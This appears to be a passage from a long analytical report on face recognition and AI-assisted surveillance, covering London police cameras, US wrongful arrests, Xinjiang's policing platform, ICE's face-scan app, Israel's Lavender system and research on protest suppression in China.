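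If 40% of passers-by were black and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, the chance that eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on black people would be about 1 in 80. For that chance to exceed 5%, close to half the crowd would have to be black. So the Met's reassurance is hard to accept without knowing who walked past and what test the force used. A high proportion of black people on the watchlist could also produce this result, even if the software were no worse at telling black people apart, because black passers-by would have more similar faces to be confused with, as in NIST's invented example.

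A false alert can lead to more than a short conversation. In February 2024, before the year covered by the report, a camera near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime. South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. Thompson later challenged the force in court and lost.

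### What the police gain

The Met says that the cameras make London safer, and it has some persuasive examples. One man arrested at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025 had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. Over a quarter of the 962 arrests made using the cameras that year involved people suspected of violence against women and girls. Police might eventually have found many of the 962 by other methods, but when a man has avoided them for nearly a decade, it is reasonable to attribute his arrest mostly to the camera.

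From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tried fixed cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon town centre, in south London. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports 173 arrests in 24 operations. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and there was one false alert. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, and violence against women and girls was down 21%.

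The arrests are good evidence that the cameras can find people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they prevent offences, because the Met compared Croydon only with its own past. Without figures for similar town centres that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much crime would have fallen anyway. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* (2026) reports that London's murder rate in 2025 was the lowest on record, and that the head of the Met attributed this partly to face recognition, as well as to detective work and action against organised crime.

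The force also picked Croydon because it was a crime hotspot. Places chosen after an unusually bad period tend to improve even if nobody does anything. Each operation brought extra officers to the high street, and their presence could have reduced crime even with the cameras switched off. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests took about 101 hours of operations, or little more than 2% of the six months. The cameras could still have reduced crime the rest of the time if the arrests put people in prison who would otherwise have committed crimes in Croydon, but the published figures do not separate that effect from the others.

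Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, objects that live facial recognition "treats millions of innocent people like suspects" and that Parliament has never passed a law specifically to govern it. The group also says that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. Fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest, which is consistent with that claim. But an alert that does not end in arrest may still serve the police's purpose, because the watchlists also include people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers stop to check that they are obeying court orders. In July 2025, an alert led officers to a sex offender who was breaching such an order by using a private browsing app that hid his search history, and he went to prison.

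The objection to mass scanning is harder to answer with better software. The Met scanned about 3,300 faces for each arrest, and eliminating all ten false alerts would not change that number. The force says that 85% of Londoners support its use of the technology to keep them safe. According to the BBC, respondents were asked more narrowly about using the cameras to find serious criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk of harming themselves. Someone could support all those uses and still object to having their own face scanned on the way to the shops.

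### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In most of the American cases, police started with a picture from a crime scene and later searched for a match in a large collection of photographs. The detective does not have the suspect in front of him and may not know whether the culprit is in the collection. The main protection against a false match is therefore a person reviewing the results, and people are surprisingly bad at this.

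Grother cites *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (David White and colleagues, 2015), which tested a system for screening passport applications. Participants had to decide whether the person in a photograph was also in a list of similar faces that the software had picked. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners with much more training beat both groups by about 20 percentage points.

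The task is difficult because the software has already removed the easy cases. Few people would mistake a random stranger for the thief, but the eight most similar people in a collection of 12 million may all look very much like him. Grother considers software far better than people at recognising strangers, but he thinks people may still be better at ruling somebody out, for example by noticing a small feature in only one of the pictures.

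In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Face recognition software had matched a poor-quality image from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. According to the lawsuit he later brought with the ACLU, a detective showed a photo line-up to a security contractor, who picked him out. The police treated her choice as confirmation from a witness, although she had not seen the theft and had only watched the same video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

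In 2023 the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports that she spent 11 hours in detention, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Anyone who watched the footage and then saw Woodruff could have cleared her, even with no expertise in comparing faces.

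The Federation counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, fewer than the 15 on the ACLU's list. In the cases of Williams, Woodruff, Lipps and Richardson, the police acted on a match without making basic checks.

Shops have made the same mistake. The Federation describes how Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Staff acted on bad matches, confronting customers, banning some of them and searching an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later found more false alarms in shops that served mainly black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

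### When the match is right

Accurate recognition can also cause harm, because it helps a government that wants to punish people for protesting to identify them.

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing prison for peaceful protests. The police found photographs and a video of this on Telegram, a messaging service. A week later, officers arrested Glukhin in the metro. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280 at the time, for failing to notify the authorities of his one-man demonstration.

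In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used face recognition twice, first to identify Glukhin from pictures and then to find him in the metro. The court had to infer this because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology. The government did not explicitly deny that the police had used it, and nothing else readily explained how officers had found him so quickly. The court ruled that Russia had violated his freedom of expression and his right to respect for his private life.

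The software identified Glukhin correctly, so a more careful check of the match would not have helped him. People wrote the law against his protest and decided to enforce it, but the software made it easy to enforce against a stranger with a piece of cardboard. Without the software, the police would have had to ask who recognised him and then wait for him somewhere, which is a lot of work for a €280 fine.

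Glukhin was one of many protesters caught this way. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and concluded in March 2023 that face recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police might have caught some of them anyway, by arresting them at the protest. Cameras let officers arrest people later, one at a time, when there is no crowd to get in the way. The cameras may also discourage people from protesting, as researchers have found in China.

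Iran has used face recognition to enforce its dress laws. In March 2025, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the authorities had installed the software at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran to find women who were not wearing the hijab. A guard at the gate could already see that a woman's hair was uncovered, but the software could also supply her name, which the authorities need to punish her later.

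## What happens when language, records and cameras are joined in one system?

The camera at the gate of Amirkabir University could supply a woman's name only because it had access to records that linked her face to her name. Surveillance often combines tools in this way. A camera captures a face, a database matches it to a name and a history, and language software makes the person's messages readable. Each tool's output is the next tool's input, so an officer who starts with only a stranger's face can find her address, her relatives and what she wrote to them last week.

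Joining these tools makes small facts more useful, even though the tools themselves don't improve. A car stopping for petrol means nothing by itself, but if a database also holds the owner's name, the driver's identity card and a list of the owner's relatives abroad, the same stop can be a reason to send a police officer. In WBUR's *Inside the AI surveillance state*, Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compares this to a stranger following you round the shops and taking notes. The records may stay on file indefinitely, where somebody can search them later.

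### How errors pass from one tool to the next

Suppose a camera system identifies a face correctly 95% of the time, a linkage program finds the right records for that name 95% of the time, and a translation program translates the messages in those records correctly 95% of the time. If the three steps are independent, the whole chain is right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Out of 10,000 people, about 1,430 would get a wrong result, compared with 500 for any single step. A chain of ten such steps would be right only about 60% of the time.

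The 86% figure assumes that errors at the three steps are independent, but real steps seldom quite are. If all the errors affected the same people, such as those with bad photographs and misspelt names, the chain would be right 95% of the time. If nobody was affected by more than one error, it would be right 85% of the time, so 86% is close to the worst case.

Joining the systems also tends to remove information about how uncertain a match is. A face matcher produces a score, but the database search needs only a name. If the name is wrong, the database can work perfectly and return a complete and accurate file on somebody else. The real address and relatives in that file make the match look more reliable to the officer than it is.

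Joining tools can also reduce errors, if the operator uses one to check another. Suppose two independent methods each name the wrong person 5% of the time, and the operator acts only when they agree. The operator will then act on a wrong name in at most 0.25% of cases, and probably far fewer, because two methods that are both wrong will seldom pick the same person. But the methods will disagree about one time in ten, leaving the operator without an answer.

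### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. In late 2016 the authorities began detaining them in what the government calls vocational training centres. Credible estimates put the number held at up to one million. Officials used a policing system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to decide whom to investigate.

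Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from the phone app that officials use to communicate with it. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineered a November 2017 copy of the app. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers. They could reconstruct many of the alerts that officers receive and the forms they fill in, but could learn little about how the central system works.

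The platform receives data from cameras, some of which recognise faces, from devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers, and from checkpoints. It also seems to use records of parcel deliveries and electricity consumption. Drivers have to swipe an identity card to buy petrol. At some checkpoints, people think they are only showing a card or their face, but the equipment also collects codes from their phones.

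Officials collect much of the rest in person. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 of them to visit households regularly and record details as small as a person's height in centimetres and the colour of their car. All this information goes under the person's national identity card number, which makes the records trivial to link.

The rules for flagging people are simple. An officer may receive an alert because the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, or because a household has used an unusual amount of electricity. Other alerts are for people who use a phone registered to somebody else, leave the area where they are registered, or stay abroad "too long". An investigation also starts if a phone goes "off-grid", meaning the system has lost track of it, or if a person's relative has a new phone number. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

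Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the system appears to work through rules of the form "if *a*, then *b*". One such rule is that if a car's driver is not its owner, the driver should be investigated. A clerk could apply that rule by comparing two lists, but not for a whole region every day.

Others describe the platform as much more sophisticated. In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, a set of leaked Chinese government documents. The ICIJ quotes James Mulvenon, an expert on such documents at an American defence contractor, who calls the platform a "cybernetic brain" that uses machine learning in place of human judgement. That may be true of the central system, which Human Rights Watch could not examine.

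But the leaked documents contain lists that any ordinary database program could produce without machine learning. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports that a search found 4,122 people who had used one identity card to open and close an account at least three times since September 2015. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017), from the same committee, reports that another search found 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken a foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

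### One week in June 2017

*Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that from 19 to 25 June, the platform sent local officials in four areas of southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". After checking them, officials sent 15,683 to "education and training", which meant the camps, and criminally detained another 706. They put 2,096 under "preventative surveillance" and were temporarily unable to detain 5,508. That leaves 419 people unaccounted for, and some of the local figures in the English translation don't add up either, but the gaps are too small to change the overall result.

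About 67% of the people flagged lost their freedom within days. Excluding those officials could not detain and those with no recorded outcome, the figure is 89%. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that officials thought almost everyone the system flagged should be detained. In London, fewer than half of the camera alerts led to an arrest, even though the watchlist there consisted of people the police already had a reason to look for.

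At that week's rate, the four areas would have sent about 815,000 people to the camps in a year. One week is too little evidence to project a yearly total, but the week's figures make the estimates of up to a million detainees easier to believe.

The bulletin also lists reasons why checks had failed. Some people had moved away, some phones were not registered under their users' real names, and some dead people were still on file because others were using their documents. These were reasons to distrust the data, but the committee called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to track down anyone whose documents didn't match. An error in the records could therefore make officials more suspicious of a person.

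A young woman living abroad told Human Rights Watch that an official rang her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. When her mother said 11 years, the official told her she was lying and that it was seven. Frightened, her mother accidentally hung up, then used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card. Two days later, the authorities detained mother and son for buying the SIM card and using it to call the daughter.

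### What officials did with the names

A later leak, the Aksu List, gives reasons for individual detentions. It is a spreadsheet of over 2,000 people whom the platform apparently flagged and whom officials detained between mid-2016 and late 2018. Human Rights Watch (2020) received it from Radio Free Asia and checked it in several ways. For instance, Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it. According to one entry, officials detained a woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch rang the number, and the woman's sister answered.

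Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of the detentions, and did not accuse any of those people of violence. About four in five of that group were on the list because of a relative, so only around 2% of the whole list were there for supposedly downloading or sharing extremist material themselves.

The woman whose sister rang her lost her freedom because the authorities had decided that a call from abroad was suspicious. As in Glukhin's case, the system made no mistake about her.

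Officials still made some of the decisions. One who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that after each area was given a quota for arrests, officials began arresting people at random, including drunks and people who quarrelled with their neighbours. Later, officials grew tired of the checks and rushed through them. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in his fields, and close the case when he said yes. Human review could therefore lead to unjustified arrests or careless clearances, depending on what superiors wanted at the time and how tired the officials were.

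The platform used checkpoints to restrict where people outside the camps could go. One man told Human Rights Watch that he moved freely for a week after the police released him from a detention centre. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping centre. Police told him to keep away from public places and said they updated the list every day. He asked whether he should stay at home, and the officer said that would be better than being picked up again.

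The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It says there are no detention camps, and that Xinjiang had no terrorist incidents in the three years after the centres opened. Linguists and document experts judged the papers authentic. The app and the Aksu List came from other sources and fit what the papers describe. This evidence is unusually strong for a secret police system, but nearly all of it dates from 2016 to 2018, so it reveals little about how the platform works now.

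### Glasses that find a stranger's name

People outside government can now join these tools themselves. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, which combined Meta's camera glasses with a public face search engine, a language model and people-search sites. The wearer could look at a stranger and get their name, and often their home address and phone number. In a video, the students greet strangers by name and chat as if they already knew each other.

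Nguyen and Ardayfio did not release their code, and they published advice on how people could remove themselves from the services the project used. Nobody reported any harm from the project. Because the video shows successes, we can't tell from it how often the system found nobody or named the wrong person. The language model was used to interpret the web pages on which a face appeared, which is a narrow use of a general model. The face search and the address lookup were narrow systems.

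The students had to connect the tools themselves, which kept most people from having this ability. A manufacturer could remove that obstacle. In June 2026 Wired reported that Meta had distributed face recognition code to millions of its glasses. *Move Fast, Surveil Things* (Quintin, 2026) reports that EFF's own researchers confirmed the code was in the application through static analysis, which means reading a program without running it. Their finding therefore does not establish that the feature was switched on or how well it would work.

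Built-in recognition could be less dangerous than I-XRAY if it identified only the wearer's friends, or people who had agreed to it. Glasses that could search for anyone would help a stalker far more than glasses that recognised only his own contacts.

### Face scans in American immigration enforcement

In the United States, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app shows biographical details and whether the person is under an order of removal (Cox, 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). According to 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, the app uses the recognition system that CBP ordinarily uses to photograph people entering and leaving the country.

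That system moved to the street from the border, where travellers expect a check and usually carry a passport. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have used it while detaining both suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* describes a video from Aurora, Illinois, in which agents scan children.

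Illinois and Chicago have sued the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes both agencies. They allege, according to Biometric Update, that DHS launched the app around June 2025 and has used it more than 100,000 times. Their complaint says the department's policies let agents scan anyone they "encounter", even if they don't know the person's citizenship and have no particular reason for suspicion. The count comes from opponents of the app and doesn't measure how many scans led to an arrest or produced the wrong name.

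404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that the app returned two different wrong names for a woman in Oregon whom agents had detained during a raid in 2025. A CBP official testified about the case. Because the names differed, the agents could tell that at least one was wrong. They would not have had this clue if the app had given the same wrong name twice or if they had scanned her only once.

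ICE has told lawmakers that the app provides a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. This defeats the purpose of joining records, because a birth certificate, like an alibi, is independent evidence that can expose a false match. According to Biometric Update, civil rights groups have cited the case of a US citizen whom ICE concluded it could deport because of "biometric confirmation of his identity".

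The risk of a false match grows with the number of records searched. Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group, writes that the app uses technology from NEC, which also supplies London's police, and compares each photograph with hundreds of millions of records. NEC's result in NIST's test implied one false match in about four billion comparisons. At that rate, a search of 200 million faces would give a wrong name to about 5% of the people who were not in the collection. This estimate is rough because the app's threshold and the quality of its photographs may differ from those in the test.

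DHS presents the app as a way to identify people. An article quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* reports that the department linked it to an executive order calling for a "total and efficient" crackdown on undocumented immigrants. There is a reasonable case for fast identification, because a correct match could spare hours in custody for someone who is in the country legally but isn't carrying papers. But that case depends on officers treating the result as a lead, and the same article argues that the app cannot verify anyone's identity, partly because of how DHS designed and uses it.

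Even a correct scan has lasting consequences. According to a government document cited by the privacy group EPIC (2025), ICE does not let people opt out and keeps the data for 15 years, including data on citizens.

The lawsuit has not yet resolved whether any of this is lawful. In *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, Mustafa (2026) records that the case was still open and that the government planned to ask the court by 16 March to dismiss it, arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction and that the complaint made no valid claim.

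### From a scan to a permanent record

DHS is also connecting the databases around the app. A timeline by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that in April 2025 the data analysis company Palantir received $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a platform for ICE. ICE signed a contract with Clearview AI that September.

*ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) uses court records from Maine to show how ICE's information about a person can reach the officers who screen travellers. Biometric Update's *Border biometrics move toward better gates, or none at all* adds that this information includes face recognition results, which pass through Palantir's software, and that border agents can then screen the person further. A match that one agent made on the street may therefore affect how another agent treats the same person at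 an airport months later. The second agent cannot judge whether the match was correct unless the record also includes the match score and the photograph.

ICE plans to add more connections. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations* that the agency plans to spend over $100 million on a network of analysts linking its field offices to the national centres that answer identity queries. Cox obtained a DHS document about a second face recognition app, which ICE plans to offer to local police agencies, potentially more than a thousand of them. Nate Wessler of the ACLU told Cox that this would draw local police into immigration decisions they have no training for.

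Cameras that read number plates can also link a vehicle to its registered owner. Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (2026) summarises an investigation from November which found that ICE officers were scanning plates at random, despite the department's privacy limits. The registered owner may not be the person driving, and in Xinjiang that mismatch was itself grounds for an investigation.

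The documented harm is far smaller in the United States than in Xinjiang, and people in the United States can sue, publish leaked papers and question officials under oath. But some of the technical pieces are similar, including face recognition away from the border, records on a person that agencies share with one another, and checks on people nobody suspects of a crime.

### Choosing targets in Gaza

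A mistake in a military system can kill people before anyone can correct it. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They described a program called Lavender that used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely each was to be a militant. Signs that raised a person's score included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often. Early in the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

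Like Lavender, a second program called Where's Daddy? was a narrow system. According to the officers, it tracked the people on the list and sent an alert when they entered their family homes, which the air force then bombed. For junior militants, the army allowed strikes that it expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

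The officers said that a check of several hundred names had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. Even when the identification was correct, a strike could kill the wrong people, because the target could leave his house between the alert and the bomb. The officers described strikes that killed a family when the intended target was not at home.

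The Israeli military denies the central claim and told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

The Guardian reported the same officers' accounts, so separate confirmation has to come from elsewhere, and two other sources provide it. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a senior data scientist from Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool that starts with known members of an armed group and finds other people who resemble them. He said that the army had used it in Gaza in 2021 and that people made the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with the denial. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters*, a New York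 Times investigation from December 2024 with its own interviews, found that an order at the start of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike.

Neither of these confirms the 37,000 names, the 90% accuracy or the 20-second checks, which still rest on anonymous officers' accounts. No one outside the military can say how many people would have lived if Lavender had not been used, since Israel bombed Gaza on a vast scale and had other ways of choosing targets.

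In *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024), Sheera Frenkel of the New York Times reports that Israeli soldiers picked the poet Mosab Abu Toha out of a crowd at a checkpoint in November 2023. Israeli intelligence officials told her that face recognition had flagged him as a wanted man. He says that he has no ties to Hamas and that interrogators beat him. He was released after two days. The officials said that the program, which combined software from the Israeli company Corsight with Google Photos, had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as Hamas militants, particularly when the footage was grainy. The military would not discuss its intelligence capabilities but said it tries to minimise harm to uninvolved people.

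### Comparing the cases

Israel's systems probably come closest to joining all three capabilities, because Unit 8200 also transcribes and translates Palestinians' calls. Xinjiang's platform relied mostly on records and checkpoints. The harm in these cases had little to do with how advanced the technology was. I-XRAY used the most general model and has no known victims, while some of the rules that helped send people to Xinjiang's camps were simple enough to apply with a spreadsheet.

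| System | Capabilities joined | Who acted on the output | Harm documented | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang's platform | Cameras, checkpoints, phone data and household records, with simple flagging rules | Police and local officials | 15,683 people sent to camps in one week; restrictions on movement | Strong for 2016 to 2018: leaked documents, the police app and former residents agree. The central system remains unseen. |
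| I-XRAY | Camera glasses, face search, a language model and people-search sites | Two students | None reported | A public demonstration with no error rate |
| Mobile Fortify and linked platforms | Face recognition, immigration records and data-sharing software | Federal immigration agents | A woman given two wrong names; a citizen reportedly treated as deportable | Good for individual incidents, from testimony and official records. The scan count is an allegation, and the error rate is unknown. |
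| Lavender and Where's Daddy? | Surveillance records, scoring and location tracking | Intelligence officers and the air force | Deaths of families and of people wrongly marked, according to officers | Detailed but anonymous; partly corroborated; the military denies the central claim |
| Face recognition at Gaza checkpoints | Cameras and a list of wanted people | Soldiers and interrogators | Wrongful detention and an alleged beating | A named victim and anonymous officials; no error rate |

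## How much of the harm comes from the AI and how much from the people using it?

The simple rules behind many detentions in Xinjiang suggest that the size of a harm is a poor guide to how much the software contributed. A better measure is the counterfactual effect, which is how much less harm there would have been without the AI.

Suppose a police force detains 1,000 people whom a program has flagged. If informants and paper files would have led officers to 900 of them anyway, the program added 100 detentions, even though its output appears in all 1,000 case files. A very harmful system can therefore contain AI that adds little to the harm. The program can even reduce the number of detentions, if officers would otherwise have rounded up a whole neighbourhood.

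The percentage of the harm due to the AI and the percentage due to people need not add up to 100%. Suppose that the force would have detained 400 of the 1,000 without the program, and nobody without its officers. Taking away the program would then prevent 600 detentions, while taking away the officers would prevent all 1,000. These figures add up to more than 1,000 because 600 of the detentions needed both the program and the officers.

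Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the AI, so they have to compare places or times that are alike in almost everything except the technology. The most ambitious attempt concerns face recognition and protest in China.

### Did face recognition reduce protest in China?

Comparing China before and after its police had face recognition would not isolate the software's effect. According to WBUR (2024), the country's spending on domestic security rose 24-fold between 1991 and 2020, and the money paid for much besides cameras. Comparing cities would not isolate the effect either, because police buy the software where they expect trouble. The cities with the most face recognition could therefore have the most protests even if the software prevented some.

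Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used the weather to try to get round this problem. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from news reports. They also collected 2,997,105 government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which 28,023 were between public security agencies, such as police departments, and companies that make face recognition software. They matched the episodes to the contracts by prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and the surrounding countryside.

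The records show that unrest led police to buy more face recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how far figures typically are from their average), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

To find out whether the purchases then reduced unrest, the researchers needed something that affects protest but is unrelated to what the police have bought. They used the weather. A storm, for example, can keep a crowd at home or cause the hardship that people protest about. They took 18 daily measures, such as thunder, rain and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. Two of the three strongest combinations mattered only on days when there was unrest somewhere else in China.

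They then tested whether weather that favours protest had less effect where the police already had more face recognition. Without its control variables, their model is

unrest = *a* × stock + *b* × weather + *c* × stock × weather

Here "stock" is the amount of face recognition that the police had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. All three quantities are measured in standard deviations from their averages. If face recognition dampens protest, *c* should be negative.

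In the basic version, *b* is about 0.92 and *c* about −0.23. When the weather becomes one standard deviation more favourable to protest, unrest rises by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of face recognition, and by 0.69, a quarter less, in a prefecture whose stock is one standard deviation above average. The effect of the weather fell by at least half where the police had also bought a lot of high-resolution cameras, but cameras without the software made no difference.

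So face recognition seems to have weakened the protests that break out when conditions favour them. The study does not establish how many protests the technology prevented overall, because that depends mainly on *a*, which is unreliable because the police buy the software where unrest is likely. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* repeats the researchers' caution that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" on unrest.

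### How far to trust the result

The weather is outside anyone's control, but police forces chose to buy face recognition, and those that did may have done other things at the same time that kept crowds down. Beraja and colleagues tested several explanations of this kind. Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against the idea that well-run cities simply have more technology and fewer protests. Neither a prefecture's past unrest nor its leader's chances of promotion made a noticeable difference, and allowing for police hiring left the result almost unchanged. None of these tests covers the use of informants, which software contracts would not record.

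The estimated reduction of a quarter is also statistically uncertain. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result just misses the usual 5% significance level. If the estimates for police purchases and other public purchases are treated as independent, a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance about one time in ten. Unrest was very unevenly spread. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few turbulent places may account for much of the finding.

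Another reason for doubt is that protest in China has continued. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026) that incidents of dissent kept rising as digital surveillance deepened. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 events that year, 44% more than in 2024. But protest might have risen even more without face recognition, and Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may well be suppressing some dissent.

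The counts depend heavily on censorship. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier, and attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February. A similar campaign at the start of 2024 had reduced the number of protests that outsiders could see, so the 44% rise in 2025 probably started from a count that was too low. UDN's *自由之家：中國第3季爆發近千起抗議事件* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the monitor's estimate that China has about 100,000 collective protests a year. If that is right, the monitor found about one in 19 in 2025.

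Censorship could distort the AI-tocracy study too. If the police forces with the most face recognition were also the best at keeping protests out of the news, a fall in news reports could look like a fall in protests. Beraja and colleagues reply that the Chinese authorities did not generally censor news of local unrest during the study period. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently. This defence is reasonable for data from 2014 to 2020 but would be harder to make for data from 2026.

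### Informants and officials

In *The Sentinel State* (2023), Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues that China's surveillance relies chiefly on people. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people, or 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, act as general informants, mostly without pay. He pieced together the figures from yearbooks in which local governments report their achievements, and they exclude the more specialised informants whom the police recruit themselves.

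Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that only about 3% of what general informants report concerns people the state regards as enemies, and the rest describes what is going on in society. That information may be more useful to a ruler than it sounds. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) argues that rulers want both to suppress dissent and to know what people really think, and that suppressing dissent makes it harder to know what people think. A ruler can use a camera to identify someone at a protest, but not to learn that the whole street is furious about unpaid wages.

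Pei also considers the technology easy to evade. A mask or a hat makes a face much harder to recognise, and people can leave their phones at home, but they don't know which colleague is an informant. Even so, he calls the Chinese system much more powerful than East Germany's Stasi because of its technology. If someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai, the police in Shanghai know where they are as soon as they switch on their phone.

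Surveillance in Xinjiang also required many people. According to Human Rights Watch, the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit households. If they all served at once, there was about one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region.

Pei asks which part of the whole system contributes most, while Beraja and colleagues, in the AI-tocracy study, ask what happens when a police force adds more face recognition to the people it already has. Their conclusions are compatible because the software would achieve very little without informants and officials, but adding more of it while they are in place could still reduce protest. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability.

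Each side also relies on documents that cover only part of the system. Purchasing contracts list software and cameras, while yearbooks report on meetings, informants and people under watch. Pei acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the technical side works, because the details are secret. His evidence that the system uses an enormous amount of labour is strong, but it shows much less about how well the system would work without its computers.

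The AI-tocracy study found that police departments hired fewer people a year after buying face recognition, and that a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. The software probably replaced some patrolling and created work for people who could interpret its results.

### The price of listening to everyone

The Diplomat (2024) reports that the Stasi had 91,000 full-time officers, about 0.6% of East Germany's population. At the same ratio, China would have 8.4 million secret police, but its main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents, and the country has about two million uniformed police. Historians usually put the number of Stasi informants in 1989 at between 170,000 and 190,000, a little over 1% of the population. China seems to have roughly as many informants per head as East Germany did, but far fewer secret police.

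Software does not explain the whole difference, which Pei attributes mainly to how surveillance is organised. Party committees at every level of government spread the work among universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies, so people who are not police officers do much of it.

Listening is a clearer case of work that software can take over. Suppose a government wants to listen to an hour of phone calls a day from each of ten million people. One person can listen for eight hours a day, so the government needs 1.25 million listeners on duty every day, or 1.75 million staff if each works five days a week. The listeners on duty alone would be nearly 14 times the Stasi's full-time force, for a population smaller than East Germany's. If every call were between two of the ten million, the government would need half as many listeners, but that would still be one for every 16 people.

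When OpenAI began selling transcription by its Whisper model in 2023, it charged 0.6 cents a minute, or 36 cents an hour. At that price, transcribing ten million hours of speech each day would cost $3.6 million a day, or about $1.3 billion a year. Paying the 1.75 million listeners $10,000 a year each would cost $17.5 billion. A government that ran the software on its own machines would probably pay less than OpenAI's price, and it would not have to find more than a million people it trusted to listen to everyone else.

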